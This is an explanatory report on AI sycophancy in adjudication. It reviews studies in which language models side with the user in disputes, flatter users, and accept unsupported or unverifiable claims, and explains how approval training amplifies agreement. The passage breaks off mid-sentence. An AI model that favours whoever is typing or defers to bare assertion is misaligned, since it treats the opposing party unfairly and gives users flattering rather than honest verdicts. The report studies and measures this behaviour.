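# Can sycophantic language models be impartial adjudicators under adversarial pressure?

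## What adjudication asks of a judge, and what sycophancy is

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to agree with the people who use them. Researchers call this sycophancy, and they have mostly studied it in cases where one person asks a question and the model gives an answer that suits that person's view. People now also use these models to grade work, moderate online disputes and help write court decisions. In a dispute, at least two people want conflicting answers, and each has a reason to pressure the model. To judge whether a sycophantic model can decide fairly between them, we need to know what a fair decision requires and exactly what sycophancy is.

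Suppose a contractor rebuilds a homeowner's deck for an agreed $7,500 and then bills $9,000. The extra $1,500 is for replacing rotten joists that nobody had seen until the old boards came up. The contract requires the homeowner's written approval for extra work. The homeowner has paid $7,500 and refuses to pay the rest. To avoid small claims court, the two agree to give a language model the contract, the invoice, their text messages and a statement from each side, and to ask it who is right.

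Either of them could try to move the verdict. The contractor could offer a better argument, that the homeowner once texted him "fix whatever's rotten" and a text message counts as writing. The homeowner could open with a compliment, thanking the model for being fairer than any court. The contractor could claim that he is also a structural engineer and that approval clauses never cover hidden damage. Whoever loses could keep answering "that's wrong, look again" without offering any new facts. The text message bears on whether the homeowner owes the money, but the compliment and the insistence do not. The credential has very little bearing, since an engineer may know about joists but the dispute is over a contract, and nobody has checked that he is an engineer.

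All of this reaches a language model as text. Developers train such a program on enormous amounts of writing to predict what comes next, then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The prompt is all the text the model is given before it answers, including any standing instructions, the documents and the messages so far. The user is the person whose messages the model answers. In the deck case, that could be the homeowner, the contractor, or a mediator who pastes in both statements, and the verdict may depend on which of them it is. Researchers call a model an LLM judge (LLM stands for large language model) when someone asks it to score, compare or decide between things submitted to it. A courtroom has rules about who may speak, when, and on what, but a party's statement to a model can mix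 compliments with evidence, with nothing to mark which is which.

### What a judge owes the parties

An adjudicator, whether a judge, an arbitrator or a model, decides a dispute between parties with a stake in the verdict by applying a standard to facts and arguments. *The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct 2002* (2002) sets out what the role demands. The Judicial Group on Strengthening Judicial Integrity, made up of chief justices and other senior judges mostly from common-law countries, drafted the code, and judges from other legal traditions reviewed the draft. The code treats independence and impartiality as separate values. Independence requires a judge to decide on the facts and the law, free of inducements, pressures and threats "from any quarter or for any reason". Impartiality requires a judge to act "without favour, bias or prejudice", and it applies to the process as well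 as to the decision. The code also lists "irrelevant grounds", such as race, religion and social and economic status, on which a judge may not treat people differently.

Impartiality means deciding a case on its merits, so that changing who the parties are or how they present themselves does not change the verdict. Judicial independence means protecting the adjudicator from those who could reward or punish it for a verdict.

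A judge can have independence without impartiality, or the reverse. Suppose the deck case goes to a judge with life tenure and a salary nobody can cut, who once lost money to a roofer and has disliked contractors ever since. She is independent but partial. Now suppose it goes to a judge whom the mayor can dismiss at any time, and the homeowner is the mayor's brother. If this judge reads the text message, finds that it counts as written approval and orders the brother to pay, he has decided impartially without being independent. Legal systems are designed not to rely on that sort of courage, which is one reason they give judges secure tenure and have rules on when a judge must step aside. A court in Canada's Northwest Territories went further, holding that a judge without independence cannot count as impartial in the institutional sense.

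A model has no salary to lose, but its developer can retrain it and whoever deploys it can rewrite its instructions, and either may care how it rules. The model may therefore lack independence even if neither party to the dispute can sway it.

Adjudicators also owe both sides a hearing, a duty lawyers call *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"). A hearing is worth having only if it can change the result. If the judge has stopped listening before the contractor produces the text message, the contractor has been given only a turn to speak. Canadian judges have defined bias as a predisposition that leaves the mind less than fully open to persuasion. By that definition, a judge who can't be persuaded fails the test of impartiality, as a bribed judge does. The judge in the deck case must therefore be willing to change the ruling because of the text message, but not because of the compliment.

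### Sycophancy and the things that resemble it

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise its user at the expense of accuracy or fairness. Much agreement harms neither, so the hard part is deciding when it does. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a rule with three conditions, all of which must hold. First, the user gives a cue, such as stating a belief, citing an authority or pushing back on an earlier answer. Second, the response shifts toward that cue. Third, the shift makes the reasoning worse, for example because the model leaves a premise unexamined or drops a caveat it should have kept.

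Suppose the homeowner is the user and writes that she obviously doesn't owe the extra $1,500. If the model replies that an unexpected bill is frustrating and then rules for the contractor because of the text message, it has been polite. If it rules for her and ignores the text message, all three conditions hold.

Sycophancy differs from both plain error and fixed bias. A model that misreads the approval clause will misread it no matter who is asking, and a better model or a second reading may fix the problem. A model with a fixed bias toward homeowners over tradespeople would favour homeowners even when the contractor was typing, whereas a sycophantic model would tend to side with whoever was typing. Fixed bias and sycophancy are both failures of impartiality, but a party can exploit only sycophancy by choosing its words.

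Legitimate change of mind is the hardest to distinguish from sycophancy. Suppose the model has found for the contractor, and the homeowner then produces a later text, sent before the work began, in which she withdrew her approval. The new evidence justifies reversing the verdict, even though the reversal looks the same as caving in to a disappointed user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) makes this distinction central. On its account, a model goes wrong when it gives a user's assertion more weight than the evidence available at the time supports, whatever the right answer later proves to be. Li and colleagues do not require a false answer either, so a model can reach the correct verdict sycophantically. For example, the homeowner may really owe nothing, but if the model agrees only because she asked for the fourth time, it would have yielded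 to the same pressure from the contractor.

Shapira and colleagues also question whether sycophancy is a bid for approval, as is usually assumed. They told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would, and the user's false belief skewed answers about equally in both conditions. If that carries over to disputes, hiding the verdict from the parties will not remove the effect. The result also suggests that models may give too much weight to a bare assertion whoever makes it, including a party who is not the user. Disputes therefore need a wider term than sycophancy, and this report uses "undue persuasion" to mean a change of verdict caused by something that has no bearing on the merits. Sycophancy toward a user is one source of it, and a preference for whichever statement comes first would be another.

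### A swap test for undue persuasion

Checking verdicts against the right answer is a poor way to detect undue persuasion, because many disputes have no agreed right answer. *BASIL* (2025), a proposal for measuring sycophancy, raises this objection to accuracy scores and adds that a message researchers write to provoke sycophancy may contain real evidence, in which case changing the answer may be rational.

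A swap test avoids both problems. It keeps the facts and arguments the same, changes only who speaks, in what order or with what title, and checks whether the verdict changes. For the deck case, this means running the dispute with the homeowner as the user and again with the contractor as the user, putting the contractor's statement first and then second, and deleting the words "structural engineer". Each version needs several runs because models can give different answers to identical prompts. If the contractor wins nine runs in ten when he is the user and four in ten when the homeowner is, we can tell, without knowing who should win, that something other than the contract is affecting the verdict.

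Shapira and colleagues tested a version of this on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, and on the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6 from OpenAI. They took multiple-choice exam questions that the models had answered correctly, added a statement supporting a wrong option, and varied the statement's supposed source. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it was attributed to the user than when it was attributed to a neutral third party. This is a clear case of undue persuasion, because the change in source gave the models no better reason to accept the claim.

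They followed it far more often still when it came from an apparently credible outside source. Applying the test here takes some judgement, because a textbook is better evidence than a hunch, and a model that gave them equal weight would be a poor judge. A swap shows that something influenced the verdict, but the influence was undue only if the thing swapped has no bearing on the merits. That is easy to settle for speaking order but can be contentious for a person's title. If the parties were arguing about whether the joists were unsafe, the opinion of a real engineer would count for something.

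Passing the test isn't enough, because a model that rejected every claim for extra payment would also pass every swap. The swaps are therefore best paired with the reverse experiment, in which the speakers stay the same, the text message is deleted, and the verdict should change.

The parties' impressions are a poor substitute for either experiment. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. A homeowner who won because she was the one typing may well think the model was fair. The Judicial Group on Strengthening Judicial Integrity wanted justice to be seen to be done as well as done. The two often go together with human judges, but a sycophantic model may seem fair when it isn't.

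### Open to reasons, closed to pressure

A good adjudicator would pass both experiments. The evidence so far suggests that current models find this combination hard.

Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted a position when the user backed it and when a source described as reliable backed it. The models had first answered half of the questions incorrectly, and on those the added statement supported the correct answer, so adopting it would have been an improvement. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and the reliable source's position 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. A court would want a judge who rarely accepts a bare assertion and usually accepts a well-supported claim, and neither model came close to that. Opus 5 looks like much the better judge only when sycophancy is considered alone.

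Attempts to reduce sycophancy ran into the same problem. The researchers added instructions that warned models against deferring to the user and mentioned no other source. Deference to the user and acceptance of reliable sources both fell, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87 across the frontier models. In models with public weights, the researchers found a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. This reduced sycophancy but also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

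These were exam questions with known answers, and none involved two opposed advocates, so the figures do not transfer directly to a dispute over a deck. They do show why a low sycophancy score is weak evidence of impartiality. An adjudicator chosen on that score alone may ignore both the compliment and the text message.

### Where models already take part in disputes

Most LLM judges are used outside the legal system. Li and colleagues note that developers and researchers in many fields use them to assess open-ended answers at scale, often where there is no clear right answer. Anyone who submits work to such a judge and wants a good score is in much the same position as a party to a court case.

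In courts, models mostly assist. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of US federal judges. Over 60% had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work, most commonly for legal research, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Xavier Rodriguez, a Texas federal judge who co-wrote the survey, has an AI tool turn the filings in a case into a timeline and a list of each side's claims before a hearing, according to *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026). He still decides the case, but the filings are the parties' own words, so how the contractor tells the story could influence the summary a judge starts from.

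Some courts let models closer to the decision. Brazil's SIGMA system suggests templates for reports, decisions and judgments, according to the Stimson Center's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems*. In Shenzhen, China, judges make an initial decision, a language model writes reasoning to support it, and the judges revise that reasoning into the final judgment. In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) expect this sequence to remain typical. The judge is the user there, so the worry is less that the model will yield to the parties than that it will give the judge plausible reasons for a bad decision. Zheng (2026), using the court's own figures, reported that Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, about 50% more than the year before, and that dozens more Chinese cities are to get the system. In private arbitration, AAA-ICDR (2025), a large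 American provider, offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued on documents alone, with a human arbitrator confirming each award.

In Canada, by contrast, a decision set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, as Law360 reports in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. Quebec's courts adopted joint guidelines after a newspaper found references to invented cases in a judge's decision. Under the guidelines, judges may use generative AI to correct or translate text they have written themselves, but not to assess evidence, determine an outcome or draft reasons (Lee, 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?*).

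## How training on human approval teaches a model to agree

Sycophancy often increases during approval training, in which developers tune a model on people's ratings, usually through RLHF. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, even without wanting flattery, tuning can turn that preference into a strong habit of agreeing, as two short formulas show.

### From ratings to a reward

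The process starts when a rater reads a prompt and two possible answers and picks the one that seems better. Suppose the homeowner in the deck dispute has written that she obviously doesn't owe the extra $1,500. Answer A agrees with her. Answer B tells her that her text, "fix whatever's rotten", may count as written approval. The rater choosing between them has never seen the deck and is probably not a contract lawyer.

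From a large number of such choices the developer fits a reward model, a second program that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a number. That number, the reward, should be higher for answers that raters tend to pick. A widely used formula, the Bradley-Terry model, links the two:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers. If they are equal, the formula gives a 50% probability that raters prefer A, and this probability approaches 100% as rA rises above rB. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding five points to every answer's reward would not change the probabilities. If raters pick A with probability p, the formula implies that rA − rB is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

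The developer then tunes the language model itself. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this can produce text that scores well and reads badly, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The training aims for the highest value of the average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model, where the distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). In the ideal case, the best solution has a simple form:

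tuned probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 100%. A large β holds the model close to where it began, and a small β lets the reward take over. (Some papers use β for the reciprocal, so that a large β means a strong push.)

### A slight lean, amplified

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer only 55% of the time, and β is 0.1. The reward gap is the logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.20. Dividing the gap by β gives about 2, so tuning multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. If a model agreed with the homeowner 20% of the time before tuning, its odds of agreeing were 0.25. Tuning raises those odds to about 1.86, which means the model agrees with her about 65% of the time.

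That overshoots what the raters wanted, since they chose the agreeing answer only 55% of the time. The overshoot comes from how strongly the developer optimizes for the ratings, and a lower β means stronger optimization. With β at 1, the same ratings would have moved the model from 20% to just 23%, and with β at 0.05 they would have moved it to 93%. If raters had instead preferred the correcting answer 55% of the time, tuning at β = 0.1 would have cut agreement from 20% to about 3%.

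The effect of tuning also depends on how often the untuned model sided with the homeowner. If the contract were so clear that it did so only 1% of the time, the same tuning would raise that to 7%. If it did so 50% of the time, tuning would raise that to 88%. The shift is larger in close cases, which are often the ones people take to an adjudicator.

In this example, all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another. In practice, the rewards vary within each group. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that tuning then makes a model more sycophantic exactly when agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-reward answers, once each answer is weighted by the exponential in the formula above. When the tuning is gentle, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers earn more on average than correcting ones. When it is aggressive,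 the answers with the highest rewards can have the most influence, so a few rare but brilliantly written answers telling the homeowner that she is right could raise sycophancy even if the typical correcting answer scores better.

The same proof applies to the raters. Even if agreeing answers win most comparisons, the reward may not favour agreement, because which answers it favours depends on the average of the log-odds. If agreeing answers win nine comparisons with 55% of the votes each and lose a tenth with 2%, the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. Raters who tolerate mild flattery but firmly reject blatant flattery may therefore produce a reward model that favours correction.

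Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested whether real reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. This happened slightly more often when the user had challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user had suggested a wrong one.

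On most prompts, then, the reward favoured correction, and the results matched the theory. The researchers had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidate answers grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Approval training can therefore make a model more truthful on some questions and more compliant on others. However, these questions had known answers, which a reward model may have learned to recognise. A dispute over whether a text message satisfies an approval clause has no known answer, so the share of prompts where the reward favours agreement could be higher there, though nobody has shown that it is.

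### Where the lean comes from

The classic evidence that raters lean toward agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), which found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and then analysed existing preference data. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts, responses that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. This preference remained after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. The assistants they tested are now several generations old, but the finding about ratings is less dated because it concerns what people reward.

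Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia offer two explanations for why a rater with no stake in the matter might prefer an answer that agrees with the user. The rater may not share the user's belief but may find agreement kinder or think it spares the user embarrassment. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and pick the answer that seems correct. They conjecture that if the second explanation accounts for much of the bias, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this, but it matters for disputes because a homeowner who rates the verdict on her own deck is rating an answer to her own prompt.

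In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, after a backlash over how sycophantic the model had become. According to Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's summary, the company blamed too much weight on short-term preference signals during training. The formulas would lead us to expect more sycophancy when a developer gives more weight to quick approval, but one incident can't confirm a theory, and many factors affect the result of a commercial training run.

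### What users get, and how they rate it

Sycophancy extends beyond the withdrawn update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., preprint 2025; final version in *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models between March and August 2025: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven models with public weights. On about 3,000 requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than human advisers, who endorsed them 39% of the time.

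Another of their tests comes close to adjudication. On a Reddit forum called Am I The Asshole, people describe a quarrel they are part of, and readers judge whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues asked the models for a verdict on 2,000 posts in which the top comment blamed the poster. The models had only the poster's side of the story, and on average they cleared the poster in 51% of cases.

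Readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000 cases, so a model that was lenient with everyone would have done just as badly as one that sided with its user. To tell the two apart, a test must show the model each side of the same conflict.

The researchers also ran two experiments on how such answers affect people, with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read an AI response that either took their side or did not. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had given the model hidden instructions to treat the participant's conduct as either justified or unjustified.

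In the live conversations, participants who got the agreeable version rated their own conduct as 25% more right than the other participants rated theirs, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined quarrels, the differences were 62% and 28%. In both experiments, participants rated the agreeable responses 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again.

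Of these results, the quality ratings matter most for training, because developers collect ratings of this kind. People with a stake in a quarrel gave higher ratings to the model that took their side. They also described it as objective and fair about as often as others described a model that did not take their side, so asking raters to reward fairness might not help much.

A clear weakness of the live experiment is that it compared flattery only with reproach. Its comparison model had instructions to treat the user's conduct as morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done, and no group of participants went without AI advice.

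### Sycophantic advice that narrows disagreement

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included such a group in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, but they studied economic choices, whereas Cheng and colleagues had studied quarrels. In March 2026, they had 1,510 American participants each complete ten tasks from a set of 30. The tasks included sharing money with a stranger, investing, estimating a tax bill and deciding how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or chatted for a few minutes with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o before deciding. In some chats, the model had extra instructions to make participants feel confident in their leaning.

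Even without those instructions, the chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and on average 62% of the considerations it raised favoured that side. In all 30 tasks, it agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticised.

Yet the chatbot's advice pulled people away from their first leaning. Participants who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had decided alone. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery, and accuracy did improve slightly on tasks with a correct answer. The extra instructions to flatter shrank the narrowing effect, but did not push participants further apart than they would have been with no chat.

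This is reassuring when people consult a model and then decide for themselves, but much less so when the model decides. A participant who hears six arguments for her side and four against can still realise that one of the four settles the matter. If a model favours one side in the same way when it writes a verdict, no participant is there to correct it. The human judges who turn a model's draft into a judgment are better placed to do so, provided they weigh the arguments afresh.

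The two studies also got different results on what people like, but they compared different levels of sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants preferred a model about as agreeable as commercial ones to one that found fault. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the commercial level of sycophancy with a much higher one, and participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Both results make sense if people enjoy some validation but tire of too much.

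Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's models may already be close to the level of sycophancy users like best. If they are right, neither approval training nor commercial pressure should keep making models more sycophantic. But users choose that level for their own comfort. When a homeowner asks a model to judge a dispute with a contractor, the contractor has no say in how much the model validates the homeowner.

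### Whether newer models are improving

Earlier research had found that sycophancy tends to increase as models get larger, which would make it less likely that progress will fix the problem. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the standard opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and sycophancy did not increase steadily from older to newer models.

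Anthropic's own tests suggest that its newer models are less sycophantic. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on testing published with the models on September 1, found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic overall than the company's previous models. AI investigators ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with each model, and an AI judge scored the transcripts for many things, including "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". Anthropic also described sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6.

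These results rank Claude models against one another but do not show what percentage of answers are sycophantic. Anthropic cautions that the absolute scores are often difficult to interpret. The investigators and the judge were also Claude models, so the results could omit forms of agreement that Claude models tend to overlook.

A model can also score better on this kind of test by dropping excessive praise and needless apologies, yet still put too much weight on a bare assertion, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in the exam-question experiment by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad. The September system card reports a similar mismatch. Mythos 5.1 scored better on sycophancy than earlier models, but it was more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify. The second result would matter at least as much to someone choosing an adjudicator.

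### One rater, two parties

The formulas assign a reward to each pair of prompt and answer, and "agreeing" means agreeing with whatever position the prompt conveys, whether the homeowner's or the contractor's. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia point out that the raters' bias can favour agreement with either side of the same topic, depending on which position the prompt takes.

Balancing the training data between the two sides of a dispute would not be enough to make a model neutral. Suppose a developer collected ratings on equal numbers of prompts from homeowners and contractors. If raters leaned toward agreement in both halves, the model would learn to tell homeowners that they owe nothing and contractors that they should be paid, so it would still favour whoever was typing. The same researchers propose penalising agreement during training when the user is wrong, but this requires the developer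 to know who is wrong, which in a dispute is what the model has to decide.

The model's verdict is harder to predict when a mediator pastes in both statements and takes no side, because neither position belongs to the user. Approval training rewards a model for pleasing one person at a time, and it contains no rule about whom to please when the contractor and the homeowner want opposite verdicts. The model may go by the contract, or it may treat the more insistent statement as if it came from the user. The rater whose approval shaped the model was neither party and might have liked answers that sounded even-handed. In that case, the model may lean toward splitting the $1,500 evenly, although nothing in the contract supports that.

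## When one of the parties is the user

Many people who ask a model about a dispute are in it themselves. The homeowner might describe the deck, the joists and the bill, and ask whether she has to pay. The model then has only her account, which would trouble any judge, and it may also be sycophantic towards her because she is the user. Adding the contractor's statement would fill the gap in the evidence, but it would not help much if the model favours whoever is typing.

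In everyday use, the user asking for a judgment is usually also a party to the dispute. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Often Claude agreed outright that the absent person was in the wrong, having only the user's account. Anthropic then added invented relationship cases to its training. When tested on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Anthropic cannot say how much of the drop came from the new cases.

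### One name changed to "Me"

In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton (2026) tested whether models favour the user even when they can read both sides. They used quarrels between Wikipedia editors in which crowdworkers had already marked the personal attacks. They kept only quarrels with exactly one attack, which always came in the last message, so each case had one known attacker. They then changed one speaker's username to "Me" without changing what anyone had said. "Me" was the attacker in one version and a different speaker in others, while a neutral version had no "Me".

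Each model answered three questions: whether the conversation ended in a personal attack, who made the attack, and whose behaviour was more problematic. The third question has no official answer, so the researchers counted how often the model blamed the marked attacker. This count is a rough stand-in, because another editor may have behaved worse earlier. But the conversation was the same in every version, so a consistent shift in blame must come from the label.

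The models blamed the attacker 66.7% of the time with neutral names and 58.5% of the time when the attacker was "Me". Their accuracy at naming the attacker also fell, from 78.5% to 72.0%, but they detected attacks almost as often (75.0% of the time, compared with 75.8%).

Farzi and colleagues attribute the difference to how subjective each question is. Whether a message contains an attack is close to a matter of fact, while blame depends on tone, provocation and who started it, which leaves more room for a preference to affect the answer. The label mattered more when the researchers removed the attack from the transcript, which fits this explanation. The gap in blame between the version with the attacker as "Me" and the versions with someone else as "Me" grew from 12.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

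The form of the answer probably matters too. A model can detect an attack by answering yes or no, without accusing anyone, but it has to name a person to answer the other two questions. Accuracy at identifying the attacker fell by 6.5 points, even though who made the attack is about as factual a question as whether there was one. In the deck case, a model might correctly report that the homeowner texted "fix whatever's rotten" and still be reluctant to rule that she has to pay.

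Even when the models correctly detected the attack, they blamed the attacker less often if the attacker was "Me" (57.7% of the time, compared with 67.7%), so missed attacks do not explain the shift in blame. Someone who checks only whether a model got the facts right could therefore miss a biased verdict.

The cause is less certain. Farzi and colleagues suspect that preference tuning taught models to favour the narrator, but they also point to training data. In collections of online conflict stories, the narrator is less often at fault than the other people involved. A model that learned this pattern might side with the narrator even if preference tuning had never rewarded agreement. Some of the effect may also come from the study's design. The model had to answer "Me" to blame the narrator, which could read as the model accusing itself.

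When someone other than the attacker was labelled "Me", the models blamed the attacker slightly more often than with neutral names. This is probably the result of elimination rather than better judgement. If a model avoids blaming "Me" and only one other person is present, it blames that person. Labelling the innocent person "Me" raised accuracy at naming the attacker by 13.1 points in two-person conversations, but the gain disappeared with six speakers. The deck dispute has only two parties, so any leniency toward the homeowner comes at the contractor's expense.

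The averages also combine models with very different results. Llama-3.1-8B blamed the attacker 62.4% of the time with neutral names and 42.8% when the attacker was "Me". Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 63.4% to 45.2%. Mistral-7B dropped by only 3.1 points and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini by only 2.1. The first three are small models with public weights, and gpt-4.1-mini is a smaller version of a 2025 model. The experiment shows that some models favour the user even when they can read what both sides said, but its figures are weak evidence of how strongly the best models of late 2026 do so.

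### A bet between the user and a friend

Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, chose disputes with a right answer and a definite loser, unlike quarrels, where people can reasonably disagree about who behaved worse. They told a model that the user and a friend had bet on, for example, how many ribs humans have, and asked who won. They took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that gives each question a correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

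Each question became four prompts, in which the user was either right or wrong and the user's claim came either first or second. The researchers ran each prompt 50 times, which made 20,000 bets per model, and the user was right in half of them. If a is the user's chance of winning when right and b is the chance when wrong, the user's overall share of wins is (a + b) / 2. This equals 50% only when the model wrongly rules against the user as often as against the friend, so a model can make mistakes and still be fair by this measure.

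Averaging the published results over both speaking orders gives these figures:

| Model | User wins when right | User wins when wrong | User's share of all bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 94% | 18% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 21% | 53% |
| Mistral Large | 85% | 6% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 3% | 43% |

Gemini and GPT-4o favoured the user, while Mistral and Claude favoured the friend. With Claude, a user who had the right answer lost 17% of the time, but a friend who had it lost only 3% of the time. (Ben Natan and Tsur call the Gemini model 2.5 Pro in their abstract and conclusion and 2.5 Flash in their description of the experiments, so it is unclear which one they tested.)

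The researchers report all four leans as statistically significant, but their calculation treats the 20,000 bets as independent. They set the models' randomness to zero, so the 50 runs of each prompt would mostly have given the same answer. The effective sample size is closer to 400 per model, the number of different prompts. Claude's lean would probably remain significant after correcting for this, but GPT-4o's three-point lean may not.

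In bets between two friends of the user, Gemini and Mistral favoured whichever friend's claim came second. Researchers have measured this kind of position bias in legal cases too. When the user was one of the bettors, all four models favoured the user more if the user's claim came second. Gemini sided with the user in 61% of bets when the user's claim came second and 51% when it came first. For Mistral the figures were 48% and 43%.

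Gemini would have seemed fair if tested only with the user first, and Mistral nearly fair if tested only with the user second. Ben Natan and Tsur call the effect "constructive interference", meaning that a preference for the user and a preference for the last speaker reinforce each other. The totals would look the same if the two preferences simply added up. Either way, the homeowner has an advantage, and when she tells the story, she also chooses whose side comes last.

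Ben Natan and Tsur then removed the loser. In one version, the user had answered a friend's question and asked the model, "Am I right?" In the other, the friend had answered and the user asked whether the friend was right. The lean against the user disappeared. Three of the four models now favoured the user significantly, and the fourth did so within the margin of error. (The researchers name Claude in both groups, so one mention is presumably a slip for Mistral.)

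They call the reversal "moral remorse" and speculate, without testing it, that it arose because the people who rated answers during training had guidelines that stressed fairness. For anyone choosing an adjudicator, the reversal matters more than its cause, because an ordinary sycophancy test, with one user and no opposing party, would have predicted the wrong direction of bias for Claude or Mistral or both. Syco-bench results are a similar reason for caution. One of its four sycophancy tests measures how far a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument, and scores on the four are only weakly related.

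### Telling both sides they are right

Everyday disputes rarely have a known correct answer, so Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, gave models each side of the same conflict. They started with 1,591 posts from Am I The Asshole in which readers had sided with the poster. GPT-4o rewrote each one from the other person's point of view. The models saw the two versions separately, each presented as the user's own account, and had to say only whether the user was in the wrong. The researchers then counted how often a model found neither narrator in the wrong.

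In tests run between March and September 2025, the 11 models cleared both narrators in an average of 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama-3-8B. Larger models did not consistently do better.

The models were less consistent when they could answer at length. On average, they accepted both narrators' framing in 76% of pairs, working from each narrator's assumptions without questioning them. GPT-5 did this in 81% of pairs, although it rarely cleared both people outright. Suppose the homeowner writes that the contractor "sprang" the bill on her, and he writes that she "went back on" her approval. A model could give both the same verdict and still repeat each one's version of events to them.

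Three features of the test make the 48% hard to interpret. First, GPT-4o invented the second account, and a story told from the wrongdoer's side may leave out or soften what made that person wrong. In that case the model judged two different sets of facts, and clearing both narrators could be a reasonable mistake, caused by ruling on each account without seeing the other.

The user's involvement in the dispute may also explain less of the result than it seems to. When the researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, a possible remedy for sycophancy, GPT-4o's rate of clearing both sides fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama-3.3-70B's did not fall at all. For these models, most of the effect seems to come from the sympathetic account itself, whoever it is about.

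The score also counts only cases where a model acquits both narrators, so a model that condemned both every time would score a perfect zero. Claude Sonnet 3.7 shared the best score, 15%, and also leaned most strongly against the user in the bets. Its score could mean that it judged both sides evenly, or that it was hard on narrators in general.

### Newer models and the way people ask

More recent models do much better when the only thing that changes is whether the person in the story is the user. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took Am I The Asshole posts whose top comment blamed the poster, and compared each model's verdict on the original with its verdict on a neutral, third-person retelling. Each pair of verdicts scored 1 if the model blamed the poster less when the poster was the user, 0 if it blamed the poster more, and 0.5 if the verdict was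 the same, so an average of 0.5 means no overall lean for or against the user.

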